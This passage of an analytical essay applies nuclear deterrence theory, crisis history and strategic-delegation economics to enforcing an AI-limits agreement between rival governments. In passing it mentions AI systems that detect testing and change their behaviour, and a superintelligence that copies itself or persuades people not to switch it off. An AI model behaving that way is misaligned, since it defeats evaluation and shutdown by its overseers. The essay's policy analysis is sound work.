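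Robert Jervis developed the idea in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), but Bailo and Goldsmith (*No paradox here?*, 2021) point out that he came to doubt it. Jervis thought a state planning a limited attack could never be sure the fighting would stay limited.

In an AI agreement, a full race is the counterpart of nuclear war. The more certain both governments are that neither wants a race, the safer each may feel exceeding the limits slightly.

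### A small war between nuclear powers

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The following spring, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil, overlooking the road that supplies Indian forces in Ladakh. Pakistan insisted that the men were Kashmiri militants. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026), a history of the two countries' crises by a former Indian diplomat, describes how India learned they were Pakistani soldiers by intercepting phone calls between Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and one of his generals.

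India sent infantry up the mountains and used its air force, but ordered its pilots to stay on the Indian side of the line. By July 26 it had cleared the intruders, and more than 1,000 people had died.

Kargil looks like a clear example of the paradox, since Pakistan started a limited war a year after the nuclear tests and India kept it limited. But scholars disagree about why the two countries acted this way. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argues against the usual explanation that Pakistan was bold because a full-scale war might well have gone nuclear, a danger that held India back and drew in other countries. If nuclear war had been unthinkable, India could have used its much larger army without fear, and Pakistan would have had good reason not to provoke it.

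They also disagree about India's restraint. Kapur later quoted India's army chief at the time, who said his government had mainly wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly replied that a nationalist government facing an election and an angry public would not have held back for the sake of world opinion, so Pakistan's nuclear weapons must have been the reason. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also thinks nuclear deterrence best explains why the war stayed limited. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence can't settle the question.

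The difference between Snyder's account and Kapur's matters for AI. If Snyder is right, both governments are confident that a small breach won't lead to a race, so the injured side can respond moderately without much worry. If Kapur is right, the injured side fears that even a moderate response could set off a race, and the violator exploits that fear. In that case, the more dangerous a race would be, the easier it would be to get away with small violations.

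Either way, Pakistan didn't keep the heights, which shows that a state may feel safe enough to try a limited breach and still end up worse off. India refused to negotiate until Pakistan reversed the intrusion, China advised a return to the earlier positions, and President Bill Clinton told Pakistan's prime minister to withdraw.

### Do nuclear rivals fight more small conflicts?

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) tested the stability-instability paradox on every pair of states, measuring wars separately from lesser disputes. When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war dropped sharply, but they took more risks in lesser disputes.

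The estimate implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, a drop too large to be believable. Bell and Miller tried to replicate it in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing accepted scientific results* (2013) and found a computational error that had exaggerated the effect by a factor of several million. Their own analysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015), found no significant difference in how likely pairs of nuclear states were to go to war or in how belligerent they were at lower levels of conflict. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) had likewise found that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred between 1945 and 2000.

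Bailo and Goldsmith object to comparing every pair of states, because this gives Botswana and Costa Rica, which nobody expects to fight or build nuclear weapons, the same weight as India and Pakistan. Of the 44 pairs of nuclear states in their data from 1954 to 2010, 25 had no conflict at all. By their figures, five pairs account for about 85 percent of the conflict between nuclear states, and India and Pakistan alone account for over a quarter.

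They therefore built an artificial twin for each of three rivalries by blending other pairs of states in which at most one state had nuclear weapons. The twin for India and Pakistan is about 57 percent Egypt–Israel and 32 percent Greece–Turkey, because that mixture best tracked their conflicts before 1990, when Pakistan acquired the bomb. After 1990, India and Pakistan fought much more than their twin. China and India did not fight much more than theirs after India became a nuclear power in 1988. North Korea and the United States had less conflict than their twin after 2006, although that comparison covers only four years of data.

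Of the three cases, only the one that made the theory popular fits the paradox. Even there, an insurgency that had begun in Kashmir before 1990 may explain the rise in conflict just as well.

The newest study, *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026), partly revives the paradox. Atwell and Logan argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight through others. They find significantly more of it between nuclear states. A government might similarly violate an AI agreement through a private company or a data centre in a third country, so that it could deny involvement.

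On this evidence, the paradox holds in some bitter rivalries but not in general. But the calm between China and India may be a poor guide to AI, because their border dispute was a secondary concern for both. Exceeding a computing limit is also much less dangerous than sending soldiers across a border, so even a cautious government might try it.

### How far can a violator go in small steps?

If the violator races outright, the injured side in the running example does better by racing too.

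Now suppose that the violator runs only 10 percent more computing power than the agreement allows, and that this lowers the injured side's payoff from 3 to 2.7 per period for as long as it continues. The injured side gets that 2.7 if it keeps holding back, but only 1 if it responds by racing. Judged one period at a time, racing is worthwhile only in response to breaches that lower its payoff by more than 2. The United States tolerated the radar at Krasnoyarsk for much the same reason.

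The violator can then take more steps. After six in total, the injured side gets 1.2 and still prefers to hold back. A seventh would bring its total loss to 2.1 and leave it with 0.9, so it would race. A violator that works this out stops at six. The agreement survives, but the injured side has lost nine tenths of the benefit. If each step raises computing power to 10 percent above the previous level, the violator is by then using 77 percent more than the original limit.

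A government that looks ahead might race after the first step. Suppose that one period of racing would make the violator return to the limit and stay there. With δ at 0.9, racing is then worth 28 to the injured government, compared with 27 if it tolerates the first step and the violator stops there. If it tolerates every step and the violator takes another in each of the next five periods, it gets only about 16.

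An early response can therefore be worthwhile, but much depends on how many further steps the injured side expects. If it expects none, its advantage from racing is only 1, and a 4 percent chance of catastrophe during the race would cancel that advantage. After a single overrun of 10 percent, a government would find it hard to prove, even to itself, that five more were coming.

The race also has to make the violator reverse the step. If it could only discourage later steps, the threat would unravel from the end. The injured side would have no reason to answer the sixth and last step, because there would be no seventh to prevent. The violator knows this, so racing after the fifth step would not prevent the sixth and would be pointless too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first. Selten described this kind of unravelling in 1978, using the example of a chain store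 that threatens each local competitor in turn with a price war. Real violators are rarely so sure how their opponents will reason, and a harsh early answer may persuade them that they face a government that likes to fight.

If the violator offers to return to the limit at once, both sides would prefer that to a race. Accepting the offer is a good way to end one small breach, but the violator keeps whatever it gained in the meantime and has lost nothing by trying, which was Iklé's complaint about restorative responses. It can therefore try many small breaches, give up the ones that draw a protest and keep the rest.

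### Matching the response to the breach

The obvious remedy is a graduated response, in which the injured side answers a small breach with a small punishment. For example, if the violator exceeds its limit by 10 percent in one period, the injured side could do the same in the next. A government's threat to do this would be much more believable than a threat to start a full race.

A violator may accept a small punishment if it gains more from the violation. Suppose that a one-period overrun gains the violator 0.3 and a matching response takes away 0.3 a period later. If monitors notice only 40 percent of overruns, the expected loss, discounted for the delay, is about 0.11, so a strictly proportionate response would not deter cheating. To deter it, the response has to take away at least 0.83, nearly three times what the violator gained.

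Matching a breach also suits a violator that already wanted looser limits. If each side matches the other's overruns and neither returns to the old limit, the two could gradually escalate to full racing without either government deciding to race.

India's experience shows both the appeal and the weakness of smaller responses. After gunmen from Pakistan-based groups attacked its parliament in December 2001, India mobilised its army on the border and Pakistan did the same, leaving nearly a million soldiers facing each other for months. India never attacked, partly because its leaders believed that if its troops crossed the border there was "bound to be an all-out war", as its national security adviser put it. According to Sood, the mobilisation cost India about $1.5 billion and left it with 798 casualties. India thought the mobilisation had achieved something, since Pakistan cracked down on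 the groups for a time, but India started looking for quicker and more limited options.

India responded to militant attacks in 2016, 2019 and 2025 with limited military strikes, each stronger and wider than the last. Pakistan retaliated in 2019 and did so more forcefully in 2025. India's strikes didn't end the attacks, though nobody knows how many they prevented. Sood thinks leaders on both sides have contained these crises fairly well but need outside powers to help them find a way to stop. India and Pakistan could turn to the United States, but if the United States and China were retaliating for each other's AI violations, no outside power would have comparable influence over both.

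### Keeping a running account

Another remedy is to keep a running total of violations and base the response on that total. The seventh step in the example would then count as the last part of a breach with a loss of 2.1, instead of as a separate breach with a loss of 0.3. The injured side would also find it easier to explain to its own public a race over a pattern of violations than a race over one overrun.

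If a race starts only when the account reaches 2.1, the violator can still take six steps. The two sides could limit the violator to one step by setting a lower trigger, such as 0.6. But the injured side would then be threatening to race over harm it might prefer to put up with, so the violator might not believe the threat.

Honest mistakes also accumulate in the account. With the false-alarm rate of 5 percent per period used earlier, an innocent government would collect its seventh entry after about 140 periods on average. Letting old entries lapse makes honest governments safer, but it also lets a patient violator spread out its breaches. The two governments can always agree to clear the account, and both will want to whenever it is about to trigger a punishment that hurts them both.

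An account therefore works better when the punishment does not also harm the injured side. A custodian holding a deposit from each government could deduct a modest sum for the first overrun and more for each repeat. The injured side would never have to decide whether to start a race over a loss of 0.3, although the two governments would probably argue over every entry in the account.

### Publishing a ladder of responses

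The two governments could also agree beforehand on a list of breaches, ranked by seriousness, with a response to each. An overrun of up to 5 percent might lead to extra inspections, one of 5 to 20 percent to a lower limit the following year, and a larger one to the end of the agreement. The injured side wouldn't have to invent a response in the middle of a crisis, and the other side would be less likely to mistake the response for the start of a race.

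A ladder also shows a violator how far it can safely go. In this example, a government that wants as much extra computing power as it can get without ending the agreement will exceed the limit by 19 or 20 percent.

Pakistan ran into this problem after it described its own threshold. In early 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general who oversaw its nuclear weapons, told two visiting physicists that Pakistan would use them only if its existence as a state was at stake. After the failed mobilisation, Indian strategists discussed a plan called Cold Start, under which India would make quick, shallow attacks too limited to threaten Pakistan's existence. Indian officials said they had not adopted it, but Sood observes that the talk gave Pakistan a perfect justification for developing tactical nuclear weapons. Pakistan deployed a missile with a range of only 70 kilometres. It now says that its nuclear weapons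 deter attacks at every level, which makes a limited war between the two countries more dangerous than before.

A penalty that rises smoothly with the size of the breach would remove the convenient stopping points. But at every size, the penalty would have to outweigh the violator's gain, after allowing for breaches that monitors miss. It also couldn't rise smoothly all the way to a full race, because at some point the injured side has to decide whether to end the agreement.

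The governments could instead leave that point vague. Pakistan's planners believe ambiguity strengthens deterrence, since an opponent that doesn't know where the line is may stay well away from it. (Proposals to sabotage a rival's AI projects raise the same question of where to draw the line.) But a vague line also makes violations easier to forgive, because an injured government that doesn't want to race can always decide that the violator hasn't crossed it yet.

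## Can a risk of disaster deter when no one would choose disaster?

A government that would never start a full race over a breach might still accept a small chance of disaster over it. Nuclear strategists built a theory of threats on this difference. During the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could plausibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because the other would have destroyed it in return. Yet each still managed to put pressure on the other in their confrontations over Berlin and Cuba.

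In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) explained how a risk of disaster can deter. He called the method "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state that would never choose catastrophe can start something that might end in one, such as a blockade or a limited war, and let it continue. The rival must then either let the risk grow or end it by giving way. Strategists call such a contest brinkmanship.

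Schelling compared the two powers to climbers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But either can step onto loose gravel or stand on one foot until the other agrees to go back.

The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy sent the navy to stop Soviet ships carrying weapons to Cuba. During the crisis an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and American radars gave false warnings of missiles. Nobody had planned these incidents, and they made the danger hard to ignore. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, although Kennedy had also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

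### How much risk will each side bear?

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of disaster that it would run in order to get its way. It equals

(value of prevailing − value of giving in) / (value of prevailing + cost of disaster).

To apply this to AI, we can treat the running example's payoffs as what each side gets from the outcome of a dispute, instead of what it gets each period, and set catastrophe at −20 for both sides. Suppose the injured side has caught the violator racing. If the violator gives in, both return to restraint and get 3. If the injured side gives in, the violator gets 4 and the injured side gets 0.

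For the injured side, holding out at a risk r is worth 3(1 − r) − 20r, or 3 − 23r, which is more than 0 as long as r is below 3/23, about 13 percent. For the violator, holding out is worth 4 − 24r and giving in is worth 3, so it holds out only if r is below 1/24, about 4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the violator gives in because holding out is worth only 2.8 to it. The injured side still holds out because doing so is worth 1.85 to it, which is more than 0.

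The injured side wins because it has 3 at stake and the violator has only 1. This holds however bad the catastrophe is, provided both sides judge it equally bad. But the amount of risk the injured side can use becomes very small as the catastrophe gets worse. If catastrophe is worth −1,000, the limits fall to 0.3 percent for the injured side and 0.1 percent for the violator. The injured side would have to create a risk between those limits, but a single period of racing at the 2 percent hazard used earlier would exceed both.

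Other stakes can favour the violator or leave the outcome unclear:

| Change to the example | Injured side's limit | Violator's limit | Who gives in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 4% | Violator |
| Giving in leaves the violator with 0.5 instead of 3 | 13% | 15% | Injured side |
| The injured side puts catastrophe at −100 | 3% | 4% | Injured side |
| A small breach costs the injured side 0.3 and gains the violator 0.3 | 1.3% | 1.3% | Unclear |
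| Racing alone is worth 10, and being left behind −3 | 26% | 23% | Violator, narrowly |

The second row shows the risk of demanding too much. A violator that can simply return to restraint has little reason to hold out, but one that expects a harsh penalty may have more to lose by giving in than the injured side does. The small breach in the fourth row gives neither side a clear advantage, which is another reason small violations are hard to punish.

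The last row is the most dangerous, because each side would accept roughly a one-in-four chance of catastrophe before giving in. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* similarly describes the present AI race as a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first.

### When the loser knows it will lose

Powell concludes that there is no crisis if both sides know which of them has more resolve. The less resolute side can see that it will eventually have to give in, so it does so at once and avoids the risk.

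Brinkmanship helps with forgiveness because the violator's offer to return to restraint is exactly what the injured side wants, so accepting it doesn't undermine the threat. It also helps in the game of chicken, where the injured side would rather wait than start a full race, but might still accept a small part of the danger if that was enough to make the violator stop.

But Iklé's objection to restorative responses also applies here, because a violator that knows it will lose can cheat and then stop at the first protest. Brinkmanship can therefore deter a government that hopes to keep racing alone, but it is much less effective against one that wants only a quick advantage.

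A real contest can occur only if each side thinks it may be the more resolute. A side learns otherwise only as the other keeps holding out. Powell likens this to an auction in which both bidders pay the lower bid, because the risk both sides run depends on when the first one quits. In one of his examples, each state sees an even chance that the most risk the other would bear is 10 percent or less. A state whose own limit is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. Holding out longer would make the other side more likely to give in, but would not guarantee it, and would raise the risk of disaster.

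Powell finds that a state with a partial missile shield pushes harder in a crisis because it has less to fear from a nuclear attack. If its opponent was clearly more resolute before, the shield makes the balance of resolve less clear and raises the chance of a nuclear attack. Only a nearly flawless shield reduces that chance. Similarly, a government that trusts its own AI safeguards may hold out longer against a rival, and imperfect safeguards could then increase the total danger.

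In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell later added a choice about how much military force to use. More force improves a state's position but also raises the risk of disaster. The model reproduces the stability–instability paradox, in which a steeper rise in risk makes intense fighting less likely but minor fighting more likely.

### Have such threats worked between nuclear powers?

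Deterrence aims to keep a state from doing something, while compellence aims to make it change what it is already doing. A warning to race if the other side cheats is deterrence. After a breach, the injured side has to compel the violator to stop, which scholars generally think is harder than deterrence.

In "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail" (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to compel another state to change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They concluded that nuclear weapons may help a state defend what it has, but don't seem to help it make others give things up.

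Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in the same journal issue. He compared states that faced each other in nuclear crises and found that the one with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. He thinks such a state will run more risk because it would suffer less in a nuclear war. But Kroenig studied which of two nuclear powers wins a crisis, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann studied whether having nuclear weapons makes a state's demands more effective.

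Neither record is easy to interpret. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Bell and Macdonald list the difficulties, including choosing the cases and working out what would otherwise have happened. Powell's model suggests another difficulty, because if the weaker side gives in at once whenever the balance of resolve is clear, the most effective threats never produce a crisis for historians to count. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this kind of selection and still found no advantage, so I would not expect much from a threat of shared disaster once a violator has committed itself.

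More recent work puts less weight on risk alone. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that to coerce a nuclear-armed opponent, a state needs both a willingness to risk disaster and a limited conventional option that can succeed militarily without escalating further than the state wants.

### Where does the chance come from?

Brinkmanship also depends on the assumption that a nuclear war could start without anyone deciding to start it, as RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* points out. Pauly and McDermott challenge the usual version of this assumption in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). An accident can make a crisis worse, but even after an accidental nuclear explosion, a leader has to decide whether to fire back. A rational leader should refuse, so the threat should no longer deter.

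Pauly and McDermott argue that such a risk can deter because leaders are not reliably rational. Leaders may panic, seek revenge or misread a false alarm, and each side knows this about the other. They may also lose control of subordinates with the authority or opportunity to act. The chance in Schelling's threat therefore comes largely from the people making the decisions. These people tend to underestimate this chance because they overrate their own control over events and assume the opposing government is more united and disciplined than it is.

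The risk from AI needs less of this explanation. If a developer lost control of a dangerous system, catastrophe could follow without any leader choosing it, so even two perfectly calm and rational governments would face the risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that people might be unable to switch off a superintelligent system, because it could copy itself across the internet or persuade them to leave it running.

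The biases that Pauly and McDermott describe may matter even more for AI, though. A leader who overrates his own control will find it easy to believe that his country's engineers can keep control of a system that no other country's engineers could.

### A danger that builds slowly and stays

Powell gives two conditions for applying his model to other conflicts. There must be an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving in, and their efforts to get their way must make that outcome more likely. If racing is as dangerous as many experts fear, it easily meets the second condition, because the injured side creates a shared risk simply by resuming development.

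That risk could take a long time to build up. With the earlier hazard of 2 percent per period, the cumulative risk passes the violator's limit of 4 percent in the third period of racing and the injured side's limit of 13 percent in the seventh. If a period is a year, the violator might hold out for two years before it had run enough risk to regret the breach.

In theory, the pace of a crisis shouldn't matter. Powell cites the economist Barry Nalebuff's result that states quit sooner when a crisis moves faster, so they run the same total risk. But the basic model assumes that the value of winning stays the same. An AI developer's systems become more capable as it races, so after two years the violator may be close enough to a decisive lead that giving in looks much worse than it did at the start.

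A government that has come through two periods unharmed no longer has to count the danger it faced in them. It weighs only the 2 percent risk in the next period, and it may reason the same way each period after that.

A government may also conclude that the danger was never real. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev could see that they were losing control of events, but an AI race might give no such warning before a disaster. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in making advanced AI safe would make governments complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have led them to behave as if deterrence will never fail. Governments could then see less risk while the actual risk was growing.

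Unlike the danger of a military crisis, the danger of an AI race can also remain after one side gives in. When the ships turn back and the bombers land, most of the extra risk of nuclear war disappears. After an AI race, the stronger models still exist, and a system that has escaped may go on spreading whatever the two governments agree to.

Giving in is less attractive if some of the danger would remain afterwards. Suppose again that the violator faces a 5 percent risk if it holds out, which is worth 2.8 to it. Giving in was worth 3 when it removed the danger completely. If 1 percentage point of the risk would remain, giving in is worth 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 20 = 2.77, and the violator prefers to hold out. The threat puts pressure on the violator only through the danger it can still avoid by stopping, so the threat is strongest before either side has built anything dangerous and gets weaker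 if the injured side has to carry it out for long.

### What if one side doesn't believe in the danger?

Everything so far assumes that both governments estimate the same risk. A government that thinks advanced AI is safe won't fear a race, however dangerous the race actually is, so the injured side can't frighten it by racing.

Even a partial disagreement about the danger can defeat the threat. In the running example, the injured side will run a risk of up to 13 percent by its own estimate, and the violator gives in at 4 percent by its own estimate. The threat can therefore work only if the violator's estimate is at least about a third of the injured side's. If the violator's estimate were only a tenth of the injured side's, the risk would have to reach 42 percent by the injured side's estimate before the violator gave in, but the injured side would stop at 13 percent.

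Disagreement this large is quite possible. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, which means most did not. Better evidence may come slowly, because advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

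The United States and China already agree to some extent. Both were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues include it in their evidence of rising concern, but a government gives up little by signing a declaration, so its signature is almost no evidence of whether it would give up a lead to avoid a 5 percent risk.

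Public statements are also a poor guide, because in Powell's model a state does better when its rival believes it is more resolute. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Officials in Beijing can't easily tell from such a statement whether he doubts the danger or wants to appear willing to accept it.

The side that doubts the risk of disaster is more likely to be the violator, as with the relaxed and worried governments in the earlier example. If the injured side were the sceptic instead, it would resume racing without much worry, and a frightened violator would quickly give in.

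A government that doubts it would lose control of AI might still fear war, since Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would give rivals a reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival, but they think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, home to much of the world's advanced chip production, more likely to end in war. The injured side would then be relying on the fear of nuclear war to make the violator undo a breach, and Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons gave no advantage in making that kind of demand.

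## Can the decision to punish be given to someone who will not forgive?

A government that would rather forgive a breach could leave the decision to punish to someone who wouldn't forgive it. A legislature, an intelligence agency or a company might want to resume racing even when the government would prefer a settlement. A violator that had to deal with one of them could no longer count on negotiating its way out of punishment.

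Economists call this strategic delegation. One party, the principal, hands a decision to another, the agent. A principal normally wants an agent who shares its aims, but in strategic delegation it wants one with different aims, who will do what the principal itself would refuse to do when the time came.

### The uses of a stubborn agent

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* gives an example from car insurance. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver settling a claim out of court, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. Schelling also imagined an agent whose salary depends on carrying out a threat and who bears none of the resulting losses.

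*The Strategy of Conflict* gives a numerical example of such delegation. A player who moves second gets only 1, because the opponent knows that he will give way. If he irrevocably hands his move to a third party with a small stake in holding firm, the opponent gives way and the player gets 5, or 3 if he has to fund the third party's stake himself. Schelling adds that a firm that uses a debt-collection agency also benefits from not being there to hear the debtors' pleas.

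John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, showed why an owner who wants only profit might also reward a manager for sales. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price is 13 minus their total output. If the owners run the firms themselves, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one owner hires a manager who cares about profit plus a bonus of 3 per unit sold, the manager makes 6 units and the rival cuts back to 3. The first firm's profit before the bonus rises to 18, while the rival's falls to 9. But the rival can also hire such a manager, and if both owners choose the bonus that suits them best, each firm makes 4.8 units and earns about 11.5, less than if neither had hired a manager.

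The best-known application is to central banks. A government wants people to expect low inflation. But once people have agreed wages on that basis, the government is tempted to let prices rise faster for a while to create jobs. People foresee this and demand higher wages from the start, so the country gets higher inflation but no extra jobs. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. However, such a banker also lets employment swing too much after a large supply shock, such as a jump in the oil price. The ideal banker is therefore considerably tougher on inflation than the public, but still gives some weight to employment.

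### What kind of agent would deter a breach?

In the running example with δ at 0.9, one period of racing is enough to deter a breach, but the injured government would rather forgive (worth 30 to it) than race (worth 28). The government therefore needs an agent who would choose to race.

Suppose the agent values everything as the government does, except that it enjoys racing and gets an extra h from each period in which both sides race. It refuses to forgive only if 28 + h exceeds 30, so h must be above 2. But then a period of mutual racing is worth more than 3 to the agent, and so more than mutual restraint. It won't want to stop when the punishment ends, and if it had the power, it would start racing without a breach. A government could safely use such an agent only to respond to breaches, and only if its authority expired on a fixed date.

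An agent that hates to see a breach go unpunished is less of a problem. Suppose it gets a one-time benefit of 2.5 from having punished the violator, much as an insurer benefits from maintaining its reputation, and nothing extra from the racing itself. One period of racing is then worth 30.5 to it, so it refuses to forgive. A second period would not bring the benefit again and would leave it 2 worse off, so it stops racing after the first.

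Distrust can have the same effect. An official might believe that a punished violator will behave but that a forgiven one may cheat again next period, leaving the injured side with 0 instead of 3. A second breach would lower the injured side's payoff by 2.7 in today's terms, while the race lowers it by 2. This official will race if they think the chance of a second breach is higher than about 74 percent.

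Any of these agents would make cheating unprofitable. The potential violator would then keep the agreement, the agent would never have to punish, and the government would get its 30 without bearing the consequences of the agent's preferences.

### What if the government can overrule its agent?

The violator has to know about the agent and expect its decision to stand. Cheating is worth 31 to the violator if the government forgives and 29.2 if the agent races, while keeping the agreement is worth 30. If the violator puts the chance of a race at p, cheating is worth 31 − 1.8p, so p has to be at least 56 percent for cheating to be worth no more than keeping the agreement.

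Secrecy is the first obstacle. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that if outsiders can't see an agent's contract, delegation adds nothing to the set of Nash equilibria, the outcomes in which each side's plan is a best reply to the other's. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found that such delegation can matter more in games where one side moves after the other. In their example, one player can offer the other $1 and keep $5, or offer $5 and keep $1. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The second player would accept $1, so the first offers $1.

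In another version of the game, the second player can pay to hire either a tough agent, who rejects the low offer, or a weak one, who accepts it. The first player sees that an agent has been hired but not what the agent has been told to do. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the first player should assume the agent is tough, because the second player would have accepted the low offer anyway and had no reason to pay a weak agent to do it. By the same logic, a rival might take a costly new enforcement agency seriously without having read its orders. But governments also set up agencies to please voters, so the inference is weaker in their case.

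Koçkesen and Ok assume that the principal can't change the agent's instructions once play has begun. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) explain in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* that when principal and agent can freely renegotiate, the agent always ends up doing what suits the principal at that moment, and delegation changes nothing. After an AI breach, the injured government could order its agent to forgive, and the government and the violator would both gain. The economist Bennett McCallum had made the same complaint about central banks in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), arguing that a contract between a government and its bank only relocates the temptation to inflate.

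The problem of renegotiation then recurs between the government and its own agent, though it can be milder if something hinders a new deal. In one of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, the principal can't see what its agent has been offered, and the agent's contract makes it worthwhile to accept only a high offer. When a low offer arrives, the agent asks for easier terms so that it can accept. The principal suspects that the offer was really high and that the agent wants to pocket the difference, so it refuses and the commitment holds. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2015) extends the analysis to cases where the players have private information from the start. After an AI breach, the government probably wouldn't stay ignorant of the violator's offer for long, because the violator would contact it directly to ask for forgiveness.

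Delay is more useful. Schelling pointed out that American negotiators can hold firm when a law limits what they may concede and Congress won't meet in time to change it. Similarly, an appointment doesn't have to be permanent, as long as reversing it takes longer than the punishment. In the running example, a law that takes one period to repeal would be enough. This is a modest requirement if a period lasts three months, but it becomes much harder to meet if a period lasts a year.

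A government could also split the power to forgive among several bodies, as businesses do when they require several signatures on a cheque. *Credible Delegation* (Corts and Neher, 2006) shows that handing decisions to other firms can be a credible commitment even when the contracts are secret or open to renegotiation, but only if there are several firms with separate owners. Each firm's willingness to accept a contract depends on how the principal might later change the other firms' contracts. Governments aren't firms, but a president would similarly find it easier to overrule one agency than to win over an agency, a legislative committee and a court.

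### American laws that tied the president's hands

The United States tried to make punishment for Pakistan's nuclear programme automatic. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which barred most aid and arms sales to Pakistan unless the president certified every year that the country had no nuclear explosive device.

But the president still had to judge the facts. Although Congress had meant the punishment to depend on Pakistan's behaviour, in practice it depended on America's need for Pakistan, which was the main route for American weapons to the fighters resisting the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan every year through 1989, despite growing evidence about its nuclear programme. Bush declined to certify in October 1990, after the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989. This stopped aid worth more than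 half a billion dollars a year and the delivery of F-16 fighters for which Pakistan had already paid a large sum.

Congress left less room for judgment in the Glenn amendment, which it strengthened in 1994. Any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that set off a nuclear device would lose American aid, military sales and government credit. The president could delay the sanctions briefly but couldn't waive them. A nuclear test is also hard to deny, and India announced its own in May 1998. Bill Clinton imposed sanctions on India within two days, and on Pakistan after it tested later that month.

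The Glenn amendment had deterred neither country. Pakistan had already lost most of its American aid in 1990, so it had little left to lose under the amendment, and it was far more worried about India.

Congress itself then began to lift the sanctions. In July it exempted credit for farm exports, in time for American growers to compete for a large Pakistani wheat order. In October it gave Clinton the power to waive many of the other sanctions for a year, and he started using that power within weeks. George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions over the tests in September 2001, when he needed both countries' help after the attacks on New York and Washington.

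The Glenn amendment did prevent the president from forgiving immediately, as the theory requires of an agent. But once American farmers were paying the costs, Congress was no more willing to accept them than he was. An AI race would hurt far more people, and a legislature that had demanded harsh punishment beforehand might be the first to seek a settlement.

### How Europe automated its fines and then set them at zero

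The European Union had a similar idea about public borrowing. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, a government was supposed to keep its deficit within 3 percent of national income, and a euro country that persistently exceeded the limit could face a fine. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended each step, but the member states' finance ministers had to approve it.

In November 2003 the Commission asked the ministers to move France and Germany a step closer to fines. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's, and several other governments had deficits of their own. The ministers rejected the recommendations and suspended the procedure. The EU's highest court annulled the suspension the following year but didn't require the ministers to adopt the recommendations, and in 2005 the governments loosened the rules. The ministers were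 among the worst choices to enforce the rules because they expected to need forgiveness themselves.

After the euro crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule so that, from 2011, a fine recommended by the Commission would stand unless a large majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. France and Germany could not have escaped in the same way under this rule.

The rule's first serious test came in 2016, when the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had done too little to reduce their deficits. Each faced a fine of up to 0.2 percent of national income. That July, a month after Britain voted to leave the EU, the Commission recommended fines of zero. Newspapers reported that Germany's finance minister, who usually favoured strict enforcement, had lobbied for leniency towards Spain. The ministers let the recommendation stand. Under the voting rule, it was as hard for them to overturn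 as a fine would have been.

The reform had moved the decision from the ministers to the Commission, which turned out to be no keener to punish. McCallum's objection fits this case well. Someone still has to trigger an automatic rule, and that person's preferences matter as much as the voting procedure that follows.

### The sanctions on Iran that nobody could veto

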